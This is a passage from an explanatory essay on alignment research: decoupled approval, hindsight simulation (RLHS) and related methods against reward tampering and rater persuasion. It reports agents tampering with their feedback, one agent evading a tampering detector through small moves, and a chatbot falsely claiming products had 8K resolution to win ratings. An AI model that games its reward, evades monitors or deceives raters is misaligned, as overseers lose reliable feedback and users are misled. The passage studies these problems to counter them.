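Imitation and counterfactual oracles both require a correct answer from another source. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, instead keep the supervisor's approval but change what she approves:

1. The agent chooses an action from its policy and takes it.
2. It independently chooses a second action from the same policy, called the query, and doesn't take it.
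3. The supervisor says how much she approves of the query.
4. Training reinforces the query according to her approval. The action that the agent took gets no credit.

Suppose a flattering report puts the foundation's rater in a good mood, so she adds 3 points to whatever she marks next. In her normal mood, she gives a plain report 6 points and a flattering one 4.

| | She marks a plain report | She marks a flattering report |
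|---|---|---|
| **She has just read a plain report** | 6 | 4 |
| **She has just read a flattering report** | 9 | 7 |

In ordinary approval training, the evaluator marks the report she has just read, so flattering reports score 7 and plain ones 6. With decoupling, the report she marks is chosen independently of the one she reads. If the assistant writes both kinds equally often, plain reports average 7.5 and flattering ones 5.5. The good mood she gets from reading flattery raises both averages equally, so plain reports keep their true lead of 2 points.

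Uesato and colleagues prove this for any tampering that adds the same amount, c, to the approval of every query. In a policy-gradient method, the tampering adds E[c] × E[∇ log π(k|s)] to the expected update, where π(k|s) is the probability of query k in situation s. The second factor, the average push towards the possible queries, is always zero because an algorithm can't make every query more likely at once.

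The experiment tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks represents the agent's feedback, and the agent can push the blocks. An episode counted as tampering if the displayed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
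| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Myopic approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Myopic approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The best decoupled agent tampered with the blocks in no more than 6% of episodes, which is how often an agent disturbed them when its feedback did not pass through them. The detector failed because the agent it was monitoring learned to move each block a little at a time, and that agent tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

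Agents with myopic approval didn't go looking for the blocks, but they took the opportunity to tamper when their normal route passed close by. Myopic training removed their reason to prepare for tampering, and decoupling removed most of the remaining reason to tamper. The approval in these experiments came from a network trained on the true rewards, so no person had to judge anything. Each result is an average of two training runs.

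Persuasive writing is a harder case because it doesn't raise approval equally for every query. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise approval specifically for queries about the same action. An example would be writing a report to persuade the rater to reward reports like it. A simpler problem is that the rater has to read a report to mark it, and reading it can persuade her. If flattery adds 3 points only to the flattering report's own mark, the right-hand column of the first table becomes 7 in both rows and the left-hand column becomes 6, so flattery wins by one point with or without decoupling.

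The foundation could show her a description instead, such as "recommends bed nets, cites six trials, opens with praise for your last decision". This gives the assistant less opportunity to persuade her, but she can no longer check whether the trials support the recommendation. Uesato and colleagues expect decoupled approval to be harder to give for a similar reason, since a supervisor has to imagine the results of an action that the agent never takes. If the assistant writes the description, it can slant that too.

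Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, restricts information further by allowing only answers from a short list that people consider safe. A bare "yes" has little power to persuade, but it also gives the rater no reasons to examine. This design also depends on short sight. Armstrong and O'Rourke insist that the oracle should care only about the reward for its next answer, because a series of individually safe answers could be dangerous in combination. Two answers of 5 bits each can together express any of 1,024 messages.

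### Showing raters what happens next

Hindsight simulation gives raters more information instead of less. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that an immediate rating depends on the rater's forecast of what will follow, which the model can distort. They trained chatbots to advise simulated customers in an online shop:

1. A customer with a particular requirement, such as 8K resolution, asks about three products. Only the chatbot can see the full list of features.
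2. The customer buys one of the products or none.
3. A world model, here a language model that simulates consequences, reveals whether the purchase meets the requirement.
4. The customer compares two such experiences, and training reinforces the advice that led to the better one.

The world model can make its prediction without seeing the conversation. The prediction may be inaccurate, but the chatbot can't skew it in its own favour. For comparison, Liang and colleagues trained other chatbots on ratings that customers gave before learning the outcome.

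True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product didn't meet the customer's requirement. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. A 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 trained on immediate ratings reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71. In one example, it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When it was trained on hindsight ratings, which were based on simulated outcomes, its average rating was only 0.41, but its true utility was 0.18. Most experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model to simulate outcomes, but true utility was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own small model simulated them.

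Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of Llama 3 with 200 people, each of whom used one version in one of ten shopping scenarios.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

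The immediate ratings are almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The experiment is good evidence that hindsight can reduce persuasion within a single consultation. It is weaker evidence about training on human feedback, because a language model supplied the training ratings. General sycophancy also fell only slightly. On an outside benchmark of how much a model's answers shift with the user's preferences, Llama 3 scored 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training with hindsight.

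### Foresight against hindsight

Farquhar and colleagues object that feedback based on outcomes can bring back multi-step hacking. Their objection concerns a route that hindsight simulation leaves open by design. In Liang and colleagues' mathematics, the model's claims can affect the predicted outcome only through what the person does after hearing them. This route has to stay open because advice is useful only if people act on it.

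The exception does little harm in the shop, because nothing the chatbot says can change the resolution of the television a customer buys. It could do more harm with the foundation's reports. Suppose the first report promotes the worthless measure, and the rater sees a simulated year before she marks the report. In the simulation, the foundation adopts the measure, later reports use it to choose programmes, and those programmes score extremely well on it. She might give the first report a 9, when she would have given it a 6 after only reading it. Even under myopic training, that mark would depend on what the later reports achieved, as with Ngo's semi-myopia.

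If the simulation showed deaths from malaria instead, the same report might look like a mistake. So whether hindsight protects the rater seems to depend on whether the model can influence the standard she uses to judge the outcome. A product's features give her a standard the model can't influence, but many of the foundation's goals have no such independent measure.

The two groups also have reasons to want different amounts of hindsight. Liang and colleagues prove that a comparison based on N steps of hindsight differs from one based on the whole future by at most

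γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50, so a longer simulation comes closer to what the rater really values. This assumes that she judges what she sees by her true preferences. But Farquhar and colleagues see each additional step as another chance for an early output to earn credit by shaping later events. Of the six approval methods they rank, the fourth is closest to a simulation in which a person acts on the model's advice, and the fifth is closest to one in which the model also continues to act.

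Neither group's experiments answer this question. The shopping task has a single consultation and fixed facts, so multi-output manipulation is impossible there. When the MONA team based approval on outcomes in the loan task, a frozen model took the next step and no human rater looked at the results. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* varied how a system constructs approval, but its grid world has no evaluator who could be persuaded.

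A decisive experiment would need a task that rewards both kinds of manipulation:

1. The assistant writes two reports per episode. The first proposes a measure of programme quality, and the second uses it to recommend a programme. The experimenters know which measures are sound and which programme saves the most lives.
2. Every version of the assistant gets myopic training. For one version, raters mark each report as soon as they have read it. For the others, they first see a simulated month, year or five years.
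3. Half of the simulations report success by the assistant's proposed measure. The other half report deaths, which the choice of measure can't redefine.
4. After training, the experimenters compare the marks with the true quality of each report, to detect single-output persuasion. They then replace the first report with a neutral one and see how far the second report's undeserved marks fall, to detect multi-output manipulation.

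If Farquhar and colleagues are right, replacing the first report should make a bigger difference as the simulations get longer. If Liang and colleagues' result extends to longer tasks, hindsight should reduce undeserved marks for single reports without making the replacement matter more. Both effects could appear, in which case the simulations that report deaths would show whether a better choice of outcome keeps the benefit without the drawback. People rather than simulated raters would have to do the marking.
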